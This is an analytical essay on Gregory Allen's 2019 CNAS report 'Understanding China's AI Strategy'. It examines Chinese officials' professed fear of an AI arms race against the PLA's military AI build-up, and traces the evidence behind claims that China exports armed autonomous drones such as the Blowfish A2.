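# Gregory Allen's "Understanding China's AI Strategy" and what Chinese officials' fears of an AI arms race show about intent

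## What Allen reported and how he knew it

Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* is a report on how Chinese officials, military researchers and company executives think about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington, published it in February 2019, when Allen was an adjunct senior fellow there. In the third of his numbered judgments, Allen wrote that Chinese officials had begun to voice concern about an AI arms race, in which each state builds military AI because it expects its rivals to do so. In the fourth, he wrote that most of China's leaders thought growing military use of AI was inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively, and that China was already exporting armed drones with autonomous functions. He acknowledged that China's behaviour "runs counter to China's stated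 goals of avoiding an AI arms race."

By then China had an explicit national plan for AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued in July 2017. According to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), China set itself the goal that year of global leadership in AI by 2030. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and committed China to bringing it quickly into defence innovation. Beijing does not publish its spending on AI, but Allen put the national and local total in the tens of billions of dollars.

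The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party and not to the government ministries. It uses the term "intelligentized" (智能化) warfare for a coming stage of war built on AI, which will follow the present stage built on information technology. Chinese military writers usually put mechanised war before both. Allen heard the term more and more from Chinese officers, who were confident that wars would be fought this way. The term is still in use. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and its military commission. The PLA sees it as essential to its goals, which include matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century.

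### Four trips

Allen travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018. In July he went to the World Peace Forum in Beijing, hosted by Tsinghua University and the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs. In October he attended the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, an annual security conference, at the invitation of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and a Chinese institute for strategic studies. In November he went to a JP Morgan investor conference in Hong Kong. In December he joined a fact-finding trip to Shenzhen run by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and the Swedish foreign ministry.

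Allen met dozens of people, including senior Foreign Ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, experts at government think tanks and executives of AI companies. Some expected him not to publish their names, or not to publish the conversation at all, and he complied. He considered what they told him alongside Chinese policy papers, relying on published English translations for many of them.

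Where Allen dated a remark about war that he had heard in person, it came from the July or October trip. He was a participant on those trips as well as an observer. Claudio Bertolotti, who attended the Xiangshan Forum as a member of the Italian delegation, lists him among the speakers in *The military applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Some of Allen's Chinese counterparts had probably read his work, since he mentioned in the notes to CNAS's online edition that a Chinese government think tank had devoted a section of a 2018 white paper to summarising his earlier report on AI and national security.

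### The fear of an arms race

Allen's main evidence for the third judgment is a public speech, several private remarks and a document, and these are not equally strong.

Fu Ying gave the speech on 15 July 2018. She was vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and had earlier been a vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the "threat of the new [AI] technology to mankind", and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. She added that China wanted a leading role in writing the norms. The words Allen quotes are general and mention neither weapons nor an arms race. Allen interpreted them as a statement about international security.

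Allen wrote that the speech was given at "China's largest international relations conference" but did not name the conference. A speech to visiting foreigners would be weaker evidence of what Chinese officials tell one another. According to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum*, Tsinghua held an annual academic conference on politics and international relations in conjunction with the forum. Lora Saalman, an American specialist on China, spoke on four Chinese-language panels there between 15 and 17 July. Three of them dealt with AI, and Fu Ying was among the chairs. Fu was therefore discussing AI in front of Chinese listeners that week, though this doesn't show who heard the keynote.

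Officials were more specific in private. One told Allen that AI "will lower the threshold of military action." A state may be more willing to attack if it risks no soldiers. Others feared misperception and unintentional escalation, in which one side mistakes the other's act for a step towards war and the conflict grows. They attributed this risk to the lack of settled norms for using such systems. At a closed roundtable during the World Peace Forum, a senior scholar from a PLA think tank favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He also doubted that they would work, since AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily." This is a serious doubt because arms control depends on each side being able to check what the other has, and inspectors cannot count copies of a program the way they count missiles.

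At least one of these worries was also expressed in public. At the 2019 Xiangshan Forum, a retired Chinese major general said that replacing people with robots would prevent casualties but make war easier, as Kristin Huang reported in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*.

The fullest version of the escalation worry concerns a drone and does not appear in the report. Allen gave it to James Vincent (2019), a journalist at the technology site The Verge, for the article *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*, and attributed it to one anonymous Chinese official.

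A state is more willing to send a drone than a piloted aircraft to observe airspace that a rival also claims, because it doesn't risk losing a pilot. The rival is also more willing to shoot the drone down, since doing so kills nobody. Each government believes its own action is minor, but neither knows how the other will interpret it because, as Allen told The Verge, "there's no agreed framework on what message is being sent". The sender may treat the loss of its drone as an attack, and the rival may treat the intrusion as preparation for one.

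Autonomy makes this worse. If the machine fires a warning shot at troops on the ground, they cannot tell whether a commander ordered it or the software produced it, and the two call for different replies. Allen thought the danger "real and legitimate". It is plausible that a war could start this way without anyone wanting one. But the example is limited evidence of Chinese opinion, because it comes from one official's remark, reported second-hand.

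The remaining source is a white paper on AI security that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, published in September 2018. By Allen's account, it calls on the Chinese government to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries." The passage looks less significant in context. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), which provides excerpts in English, it is a single clause in a recommendation about ethical norms, between a call to bring AI into line with human values and a hope that all of society will share in the prosperity that AI creates. Further on, CAICT did propose that the governments of the major countries set up a mechanism for dialogue on AI development, but it also urged China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative of international competition".

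CAICT is also removed from weapons procurement. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and works on AI mainly in telecommunications and related industries, as Paul Triolo and Charlotte Stix explained in *Online Symposium*, a set of expert comments on the white paper. In the same symposium Elsa Kania, a PLA specialist who was also at CNAS, examined the white paper's discussion of "a new round of arms race", which describes American and Russian efforts but omits the PLA's. The white paper therefore shows that the phrase had entered semi-official Chinese writing, mostly as a description of what other countries were doing. The 2017 national plan has far more authority, and Allen noted that it does not address arms races.

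### The haste to take part

Allen could name his speakers for the fourth judgment. On 24 October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong gave what Allen called a major speech at the Xiangshan Forum. Ding was deputy director of the General Office of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the PLA. The aim he set out for China, to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers", implies that the country thinks it is behind. He defined the means as an ongoing military revolution centred on information technology and "intelligent technology."

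Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state arms maker NORINCO, went further the next day. NORINCO ranked third among arms makers in China and ninth in the world by revenue. (This is not the Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who writes on AI ethics.) "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," Zeng told the forum. He expected lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, to be commonplace by 2025, and called the growing military use of AI "inevitable".

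The forecast is hard to judge because states disagree on what counts as such a weapon, but the PLA seems to have moved more slowly than forecast. China was still investing in AI for unmanned systems in 2024, according to a Pentagon report summarised by DefenseScoop (2025), and a Chinese military author quoted in The Washington Times (2026) described AI-led air combat as a future development.

Zeng also said that AI might replace a command structure "dominated by humans" with one dominated by an "AI cluster." He compared today's machines to the human hand and the AI systems of future wars to the brain. Allen found these opinions remarkable but not eccentric. In 2016, months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, the Central Military Commission's joint operations command centre had published an article on the "enormous potential" of AI in combat command and decision-making.

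The PLA's later purchasing supports the same conclusion, though more modestly. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) reviewed thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting.

Bertolotti also heard Zeng speak. His *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare* gives Zeng's title as vice-director general and records him as saying that AI would increasingly influence command and control, and that automatic systems would take a leading role in direct combat. This broadly matches Allen's account, but Bertolotti does not mention the 2025 date or the battlefield without people. He also quotes Zeng on supremacy in "the intelligence sector", which sounds like spying, where Allen has "intelligence supremacy", which sounds like machine intelligence. Quotations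 from a conference like this one come through interpreters and note-takers, so their general sense is more reliable than their exact wording.

Allen based the fourth judgment on actions as well as speeches. In early 2018, China's defence ministry set up two research centres in Beijing, one for unmanned systems and one for AI, and each had more than 100 research staff within the year. He also cited drone sales in the Middle East, including the Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter drone whose maker advertised that it could carry out strikes autonomously.

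Allen also explained the haste. Chinese planners saw AI as a chance for "leapfrog development", in which a country that is behind skips a stage. On this theory, America's aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft become a burden because the groups with an interest in keeping them resist change. A Chinese think-tank scholar told Allen that the United States would probably spend too much maintaining such systems and too little on whatever made them obsolete.

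When Allen presented the report to an American audience in April 2019, he compared the spread of AI, as Chinese leaders saw it, to that of computers or electricity, according to NSI's summary of the talk, *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Someone can see that spread as "inevitable" and still regret where it leads. Allen reached a similar conclusion, writing that China's conduct did not by itself show that the officials who voiced concern were insincere, since "lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them" is common in the history of international relations.

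Allen thought the strongest sign of insincerity was a position paper that China had submitted to the United Nations in April 2018. He also had the impression that Chinese AI researchers worried less about autonomous weapons than Western ones did. He cited the China scholar Jeffrey Ding, who counted three people from Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong, among the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter for a ban. An American organisation had circulated the letter, so the count may reflect who received it as much as who agreed with it, and Allen called the evidence limited.

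### How far the method reaches

Anonymity is the obvious weakness, and Allen could hardly have avoided it. A Chinese official who talks frankly about war to an American researcher has reason to want his name left out. Without a name, nobody else can check the remark, or judge how senior the speaker was and whether his job had anything to do with weapons.

The lack of any count seems to me more damaging, or would to anyone who wanted to know how common the fear was.

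Allen wrote that "many other Chinese diplomats and PLA think tank scholars" echoed Fu Ying in private, and that "most of China's leadership" saw military AI as inevitable. He did not say how many people he asked, how many raised the subject unprompted or how many were unworried. He had dozens of meetings, some of them with company executives, so he could have met five anxious officials or thirty.

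The setting also shaped what he heard. Foreigners attend the Xiangshan Forum at the host government's invitation, and Chinese speakers know they are listening. Allen flagged this problem with his most prominent source, Fu Ying, in a footnote in CNAS's edition that describes her as playing "an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences." She was still doing that kind of work in February 2025, when, according to China-US Focus, she told an international audience in Paris that China was willing to work with other countries on AI safety. But Ding and Zeng also spoke to foreigners, and neither offered reassurance. If the hosts were managing the message, they still allowed many statements that were bound to alarm their guests.

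Allen's sources on the dangers also had different occupations from his main sources on the build-up. The first group included a legislator who had been a career diplomat, a think-tank scholar and officials whose posts he withheld. He also cited Jack Ma, chairman of the e-commerce company Alibaba, who said at Davos in January 2019 that global competition over AI could lead to war. His main sources on the build-up were a general at the Central Military Commission and an arms manufacturer. Allen warned that China's leadership is a large and varied group, and that any attempt to generalise about it is "inherently presumptuous and essentially guaranteed to oversimplify." Some of his headings still generalise, using the phrase "China's leadership believes".

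Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Brookings, 2020) gives Allen's account some support. She found it encouraging that Chinese military scientists were starting to debate safety, legal and ethical problems. Her paper is at best a partly independent check, since Allen had thanked her for comments on his own report.

Statements by Chinese speakers to Chinese audiences are a better test, and the results are mixed. In a 2018 lecture to China's legislators, which DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* presents in English, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu described a "devil camp" that considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war. He was reporting other people's opinion, and he also described an optimistic camp. The lecture shows that legislators heard about the fear, but not that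 they shared it.

The other case comes from the 2018 Xiangshan Forum, the first to have AI and warfare on its agenda. Yang Yi, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, took part in the same discussion as Zeng. In an interview with the Chinese news site Huanqiu (Yang Tiehu 2018, *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*), she complained of a lack of international rules and a "governance deficit" in the new technologies. She then urged China to build up "asymmetric" capabilities and speed up its work on disruptive technology.

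## Three readings of the gap between words and conduct

China as a whole asks for rules while it arms, much as Yang Yi did in that interview. The fear may be real, and China may be arming because it expects others to. The calls for rules may instead be meant to improve China's reputation or slow its rivals. Or the people who worry about an arms race may not be the people who buy the weapons. A foreign government could bargain with China if the fear is real, but should distrust it if the talk is calculated. If the people who worry have no say over the PLA, that government may be bargaining with the wrong people.

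### Fear that leads to arming

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". The steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn, even if none of them wants war.

A small game shows how this works. China and the United States each decide whether to restrain or build their military AI. The numbers rank the outcomes for each country, with China's listed first, and higher is better.

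| | United States restrains | United States builds |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **China builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Building gets China 4 instead of 3 if the United States restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the United States also builds. China therefore builds whichever it expects. The United States reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each, in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, although both would have preferred 3. A Chinese official in this position could honestly tell Allen that he dreaded an arms race while his government took part in one. Allen describes this outcome in the CNAS report when he remarks that it is common to lament such races while taking part in them.

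The game does not specify whether building alone is worth 4 because it brings safety or because it brings dominance. Suppose China does not want a lead, so building alone is worth only 2.5 to it, less than mutual restraint. China now does best to hold back if the United States does, but it still gets only 1 if it holds back alone. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the United States is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If it thinks the likelihood is lower, it builds, and an outsider who sees only the building cannot tell whether China wants a lead.

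States also face each other year after year, so they can punish cheating. With the numbers in the table, a cheat gains a point in the first year and loses a point in every later year, once the other side stops holding back. Restraint is the better choice as long as each state values next year at least half as much as this one. If cheating goes unnoticed for three years, each state must value next year at least about 0.8 times as much as this one. A PLA scholar told Allen's roundtable that AI is hard to monitor, which matters because slow detection can ruin a bargain that both sides want.

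Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, if such weapons exist. Military AI offers few chances to do this. Software that recognises targets is as useful to an invader as to a defender, and Kania pointed out in her Brookings paper that people can't tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it.

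Allen's view is close to this explanation. Jinghan Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, called the situation a "security dilemma," arguing that anxiety in Washington and Beijing was driving both to invest. Chinese interest in military AI grew sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping its lead through new technology and after AlphaGo's victories. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up."

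The fear also extends to nuclear weapons. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) described Beijing's concern that American surveillance systems with AI could find China's land-based and sea-based nuclear launchers, and that better missile defences could stop whatever survived a first strike, leaving China less sure that it could retaliate. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) wanted China both to strengthen its capabilities for intelligent warfare and to promote an international code of conduct.

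If this explanation is right, Chinese experts should express the worry at home as well as abroad, and China should accept limits that bind both sides and that each can verify. Almost any build-up is compatible with it, however. Some Chinese aims look larger than safety requires. In the abstract of a 2021 article, reproduced by the China specialist Andrew Erickson (2021), Kania judged that the PLA wants to overtake and not only catch up. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 of opening a new "generational gap" with the forces of developed countries, according to Wang and colleagues. But Jinghan Zeng found that Chinese authors wrote mostly about catching up, and frightened states often want a lead too.

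### Talk that costs nothing

A columnist in The Washington Times (2019) responded to Allen's findings with "Something smells." The columnist argued that China had spent billions on AI and was now calling for worldwide agreements that might mean worldwide controls. Kania made a more careful version of this argument about China's position at the United Nations on autonomous weapons. She connected that position with "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain and discredit an opponent while escaping the constraints oneself.

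Chinese officials have plausible motives for warning about an AI arms race. Limits on a technology constrain the leader most, and the Chinese writers Jinghan Zeng read mostly thought the United States was the leader. Such a warning also makes the speaker look responsible, whether or not anyone acts on it.

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese authorities edit the public record. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Allen said that he had written down Zeng Yi's 2018 speech from the simultaneous translation. The transcript later published for the session didn't mention Zeng or his presentation. Allen thought that censors had probably judged the speech harmful to China's interests. If they cut the arms executive who promised battlefields without people and kept the milder speakers, the event would seem more cautious to later readers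 than it did to the audience.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. An observer learns little from such a statement, as an invented example shows. Suppose she thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about fearing an arms race. Suppose also that 90 out of 100 sincere governments would voice the fear, as would 80 out of 100 insincere ones, who want to look responsible. If a government voices the fear, the chance that it is sincere is 90 in 170, or about 53 per cent, up from 50 per cent before it spoke.

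Hearing the same thing from ten officials would raise her estimate to about 76 per cent if each spoke independently, but would leave it at 53 per cent if all ten were following one instruction.

A costly signal works differently, because a state with hostile aims would lose too much by sending it. In a 1997 article on how governments signal their interests, James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government can sink costs, by giving up something at once that it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word. He was writing about governments that want to prove they will fight, but the same logic applies to restraint. Scrapping a weapons programme would sink a cost. Accepting inspectors would tie China's hands, provided that somebody could penalise it for a breach. If half of sincere governments would send such a signal and only one in twenty insincere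 ones would, seeing it once would raise the same observer's estimate of the chance of sincerity from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

By this standard, most of the well-known Chinese statements are weak evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, treats a long list of them as showing a real willingness to cooperate. In one, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". He was speaking to foreigners, and China gave up nothing visible by making the statement. Such a statement isn't necessarily a lie, though, and the observer in the example ended slightly more inclined to believe the speaker than before.

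Governments don't necessarily weigh evidence in this way. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied heavily on their own impressions of the people they met, while intelligence agencies looked mainly at military capabilities. Both habits are risky here, because leaders tend to overrate vivid personal evidence like Allen's conversations, and a count of Chinese drones does not show how China intends to use them.

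If the worry is mainly for show, it should be prominent at international meetings but much less so in Chinese military journals, and China should favour rules that require it to give up little.

### More than one speaker

Allen told the commission that the Foreign Ministry cannot easily speak for the PLA with authority, because the PLA answers to the party and the ministry answers to the government. By then he had worked for three years at the Pentagon's centre for AI, where he had seen the PLA decline to discuss the subject, and he no longer relied only on what he had heard at conferences.

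This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying. A diplomat may sincerely want limits on military AI but not know what the PLA is testing, or not be allowed to ask. If the explanation is right, what people say should depend on whom they work for, and agreements that the Foreign Ministry negotiates may not bind the people who control military AI. Allen's worried sources and his confident ones do have different occupations, which fits the explanation fairly well.

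The explanation fits Xi Jinping less well, because he leads the state as well as the party and its military commission. In March 2025 he told PLA delegates to China's legislature to "accelerate the development of new quality combat power". Wang and colleagues reported that one general explained the phrase by pointing to research in AI and big data. In July 2026, according to MIRI, Xi told an international AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." The two statements don't contradict each other, since a leader can want powerful weapons that stay under his command. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) noted that Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, especially of nuclear weapons.

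The division between party and government can explain why a diplomat's sincerity reveals little about the PLA, but only the other two readings, fear or calculation, can explain why the man in charge of both lets the gap continue.

### What Chinese experts tell each other

The explanations lead to different expectations about what Chinese experts write in Chinese for Chinese readers. The fullest study of such writing is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese academic database, for articles from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon". He discarded the irrelevant articles, read the remaining 130 in full, and logged the concerns and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles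 to military AI.

People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from various writers, mostly with no stated affiliation.

Bresnick found that most of the scholars he cited thought new military technologies could damage strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. They expected more pre-emptive strikes, arms racing and trouble in controlling escalation. Several called AI a "double-edged sword". They still seemed to favour building it, because they thought success would give the PLA its best chance of winning future wars. Writing for a domestic audience, they expressed both fear of an arms race and support for competing in it, as did the people Allen spoke with.

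This is good evidence that officials did not invent the worry for foreign visitors, though it is weak evidence of how common the worry is. A search for "strategic stability" tends to find people who worry about it, and Bresnick chose his 59 articles because their authors saw difficulties. He made no claim about the authors' influence, and he warned that censorship or their own caution could have shaped what they published. He also did not break down the fears by employer, which would have shown whether military authors worried less than academics.

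Jinghan Zeng used the same database and got a different impression. He selected 140 articles, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. They overwhelmingly urged China to act quickly. Two authors who objected, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". They were worried that AI might make the PLA worse at fighting, not that it might lead to war. The articles also mentioned the United States more often than all other countries combined. This focus on one rival is consistent with both a security dilemma and a desire to win.

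The most recent large review is the least encouraging. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with the PLA, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The writers discussed problems including scarce data, commanders who don't understand AI and "information cocoons" that could distort decisions, but paid little attention to escalation or to AI systems acting outside human control. Wang and colleagues called these omissions possible blind spots and suggested them as subjects for talks with the United States.

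The reviews differ in their search terms and journals as well as their dates, so the contrast between them doesn't establish that the worry faded between 2022 and 2024, as the PLA moved from theory to purchasing. The contrast may also reflect where the writers work, since Bresnick's sample included civilian academics and the later one drew on PLA-linked journals. Yuan, whose review runs into 2026, still found that Chinese analysts both hoped AI would let China overtake the United States "on the curve" and worried that it would shorten the time for decisions in a nuclear crisis.

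In 2020, Kania welcomed a debate in China that covered the threat to strategic stability, and at least a few experts were starting to pay more attention to the risks of autonomous weapons. Legal and ethical concerns were less prominent than in American debates, although the PLA's Academy of Military Science had held a conference on the legal questions in September 2019. She also thought that Chinese assessments of American intentions and capabilities tended to be exaggerated. If so, Chinese officials could sincerely fear an arms race and still misjudge what the United States is doing.

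All these studies share a weakness that Allen raised in his testimony. Articles in military journals are often personal opinion or speculation. Some may also exaggerate China's strength because the PLA wants readers to think it strong, and those readers include American analysts, even though the articles are in Chinese.

PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, is more authoritative than a journal article. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that in April 2026, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, the newspaper called the military's embrace of AI "inevitable" and urged it to move faster. Zeng Yi had also used the word "inevitable" in 2018.

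### What they tell foreigners

Chinese experts have continued to voice these worries to foreigners since Allen's report. Huang reported that Yao Yunzhu, a retired general who directed the Academy of Military Science's centre on defence relations with the United States, told the 2019 Xiangshan Forum that robots make war easier. She had spent her career in the PLA, which suggests that diplomats and professors are not the only ones who worry. But because her centre focused on relations with Americans, she may not have been typical of the officer corps.

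More recent discussions have moved away from war. At a public discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, which MIRI quotes, the AI scientist Yi Zeng (not the arms executive) said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented. In 2018, at the forum where Allen heard officials worry, Xue had presented a Tsinghua study that described China and the United States as "two giants" in a race. Both men may be sincere, but neither speaks for the PLA, and fearing that machines will escape human control is different from fearing an arms race between states.

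Chinese experts also tell foreigners things that are not reassuring. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) told English-speaking readers that both countries see AI as a key to the future military balance and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster intelligentization. A writer trying to lull Americans would be unlikely to start with those points.

Many of the worries Chinese experts express, in either language, are about whether military AI will work. Experts in Bresnick's review complained that commanders cannot see why an AI system recommends what it does, and that China lacks combat data to train one because it has fought no war in over four decades. Some naval academics reported that part of the military's data was still on paper. Others pointed out that no test can cover every situation an autonomous weapon might meet. These worries are useful to anyone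 who wants the two militaries to discuss testing, but they don't show that China's aims are defensive. A general planning to invade Taiwan would have the same complaints, because he too would need missiles that hit the right ship and soldiers who trust their equipment.

Worry about how AI affects relations between states is somewhat better evidence, since it concerns the danger of war even when the weapons work, but it is not decisive either. A government that wanted a short war over Taiwan would still have good reason to fear accidental escalation, and might therefore want a hotline or a rule about nuclear weapons.

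## The armed drone exports and what they show

When Allen wrote that China "already exports armed autonomous platforms", his evidence covered two products: large armed drones, which crews on the ground fly by remote control, and the Blowfish A2, a small helicopter drone advertised as capable of autonomous strikes. Allen acknowledged in the CNAS report that many drones of the time were mainly remotely operated, but people who repeated his findings often omitted this distinction. China's sales of large drones are well documented, while the claim about the Blowfish A2 comes almost entirely from its manufacturer.

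### The large drones

Around the time of Allen's report, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps a public database of arms transfers, counted 153 armed drones that China had supplied to 13 countries between 2014 and 2018. The United States had sold five in ten years, all to Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sells arms to more countries*.

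The total has since grown. In *The Sky's the Limit*, Madhavan used SIPRI's data in 2025 to estimate how many armed fixed-wing drones each country had ordered from China. Pakistan had ordered 103, Saudi Arabia 85, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) 50 and Egypt 42. Those four countries ordered about two-thirds of the roughly 415 aircraft on her list, and 13 others ordered the rest. Ethiopia has also flown Chinese armed drones, but she found no figures for it.

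These numbers depend on what the researcher counts as an armed drone. Alden, Fiala and colleagues (2020) counted 60 for Egypt in *Wings Along the BRI*, apparently because they included 18 of a light model that Madhavan left out. A dataset summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) lists 587 Chinese drones in 20 African countries, far more than Madhavan's figures for the continent. It presumably includes many small or unarmed ones.

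The CH-4 is an armed drone made by a Chinese state-owned aerospace company. Iraq ordered 12 in 2014, by Alden and colleagues' count. Chinese media later reported that the Iraqi army had used the CH-4 for at least 260 strikes on the Islamic State, according to an AFP article published by Shephard Media, *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*. Alden and colleagues cited an American government report that only one of Iraq's "more than 10" CH-4s still worked. Jordan put all six of its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, and two CH-4s crashed during trials in Algeria. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a CH-4 chose its own targets.

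The usual explanation for why so many countries bought Chinese armed drones is that the United States left the market open. Unlike China, the United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement that limits exports of missiles and, as Washington long interpreted it, of large drones. CNAS (2017) argued that when the United States held back, China "stepped in to fill the void". Price also mattered. The Chinese CH-5, for example, cost half as much as the American Reaper.

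The UAE is the standard example. Madhavan writes that it bought American Predators in 2013, which the manufacturer had modified so that they could not carry weapons, and then turned to China for the armed Wing Loong. But Alden and colleagues' table dates the UAE's first order for 25 Wing Loongs to 2011, before the Predator purchase. The Emiratis may have gone to China because they already expected the Americans to refuse.

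Other exporters also benefited from the opening. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), a chapter from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, describes buyers' doubts about the quality of Chinese drones and credits American restraint with helping Israel's exports. Turkey then overtook both China and the United States. Of the 69 armed drone sales that the three countries have made since 2018, Turkey made 65 per cent and China 26 per cent, according to CNAS figures in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye leads as top global supplier of drones*. These are shares of deals, which vary in the number of aircraft sold. UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation* reports that Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014 in CNAS data.

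### The Blowfish claim, link by link

Ziyan, a company in the southern city of Zhuhai, makes the Blowfish A2 drone. It is less than two metres long, weighs at most 38 kilograms at take-off and can carry 12 kilograms of guns, bombs or equipment, according to company figures in Global Times' *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019).

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, Wu Xiaozhen, Ziyan's overseas project director, told AFP that the company could add an AK-47 or a machine gun, "whatever the customer wants". AFP also reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks to buy the drone. Wu was presumably the source, though AFP did not quote her on this. The article includes no number of aircraft, delivery date or Emirati confirmation, and it doesn't make clear whether Abu Dhabi had bought the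 A2 or something else from Ziyan. It also doesn't describe the Blowfish as autonomous.

In January 2019, Ziyan's website advertised that the A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes".

Allen combined information from AFP and the website, the only sources his notes cite for the passage. He wrote that Ziyan had sold the A2 to the UAE, and gave the sale as an example of Chinese manufacturers selling drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy". He also dated the Saudi and Pakistani talks to "November 2019", which must be a mistake for 2018, since CNAS published the report in February 2019.

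Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, repeated the claim on 5 November 2019. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", even for killing chosen targets. A listener could reasonably have assumed that he was relying on intelligence, and he may have been. But his remarks closely follow Allen's report on the advanced drones already going to the Middle East, the stealth drones that would follow, and the cheap unmanned submarines meant to threaten the American navy. Allen was by then chief of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Defense One's *SecDef*. Esper's speechwriters most likely used Allen's work, in which case the speech adds no independent evidence.

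Esper kept the word "advertised", but Defense One's headline, "China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast", dropped it. The article applied Ziyan's sentence about autonomous missions to a later model, the Blowfish A3, and cited Allen for the talks with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, also dropped the qualification from its opening line, but its article noted that it was unclear which drone Esper meant, suggested the A2 as a candidate, and traced the UAE sale to AFP. Someone who saw the claim in all these places might have thought that several sources confirmed it, when they all led back to one air-show stand and one web page.

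### Evidence of delivery and use

No independent evidence has surfaced that the UAE received a Blowfish A2, or that anyone has used one in combat.

In April 2019 a Ziyan representative told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the company's combat-ready helicopter drones were operating in four countries in the Middle East, South-East Asia and Africa, but would not name the countries. Later that year Air Recognition, a trade site, reported that a military version of the A3 was "under deployment within Emirate forces". The article, *MAKS 2019*, covered Ziyan's display at a Moscow air show and gives no source for the claim.

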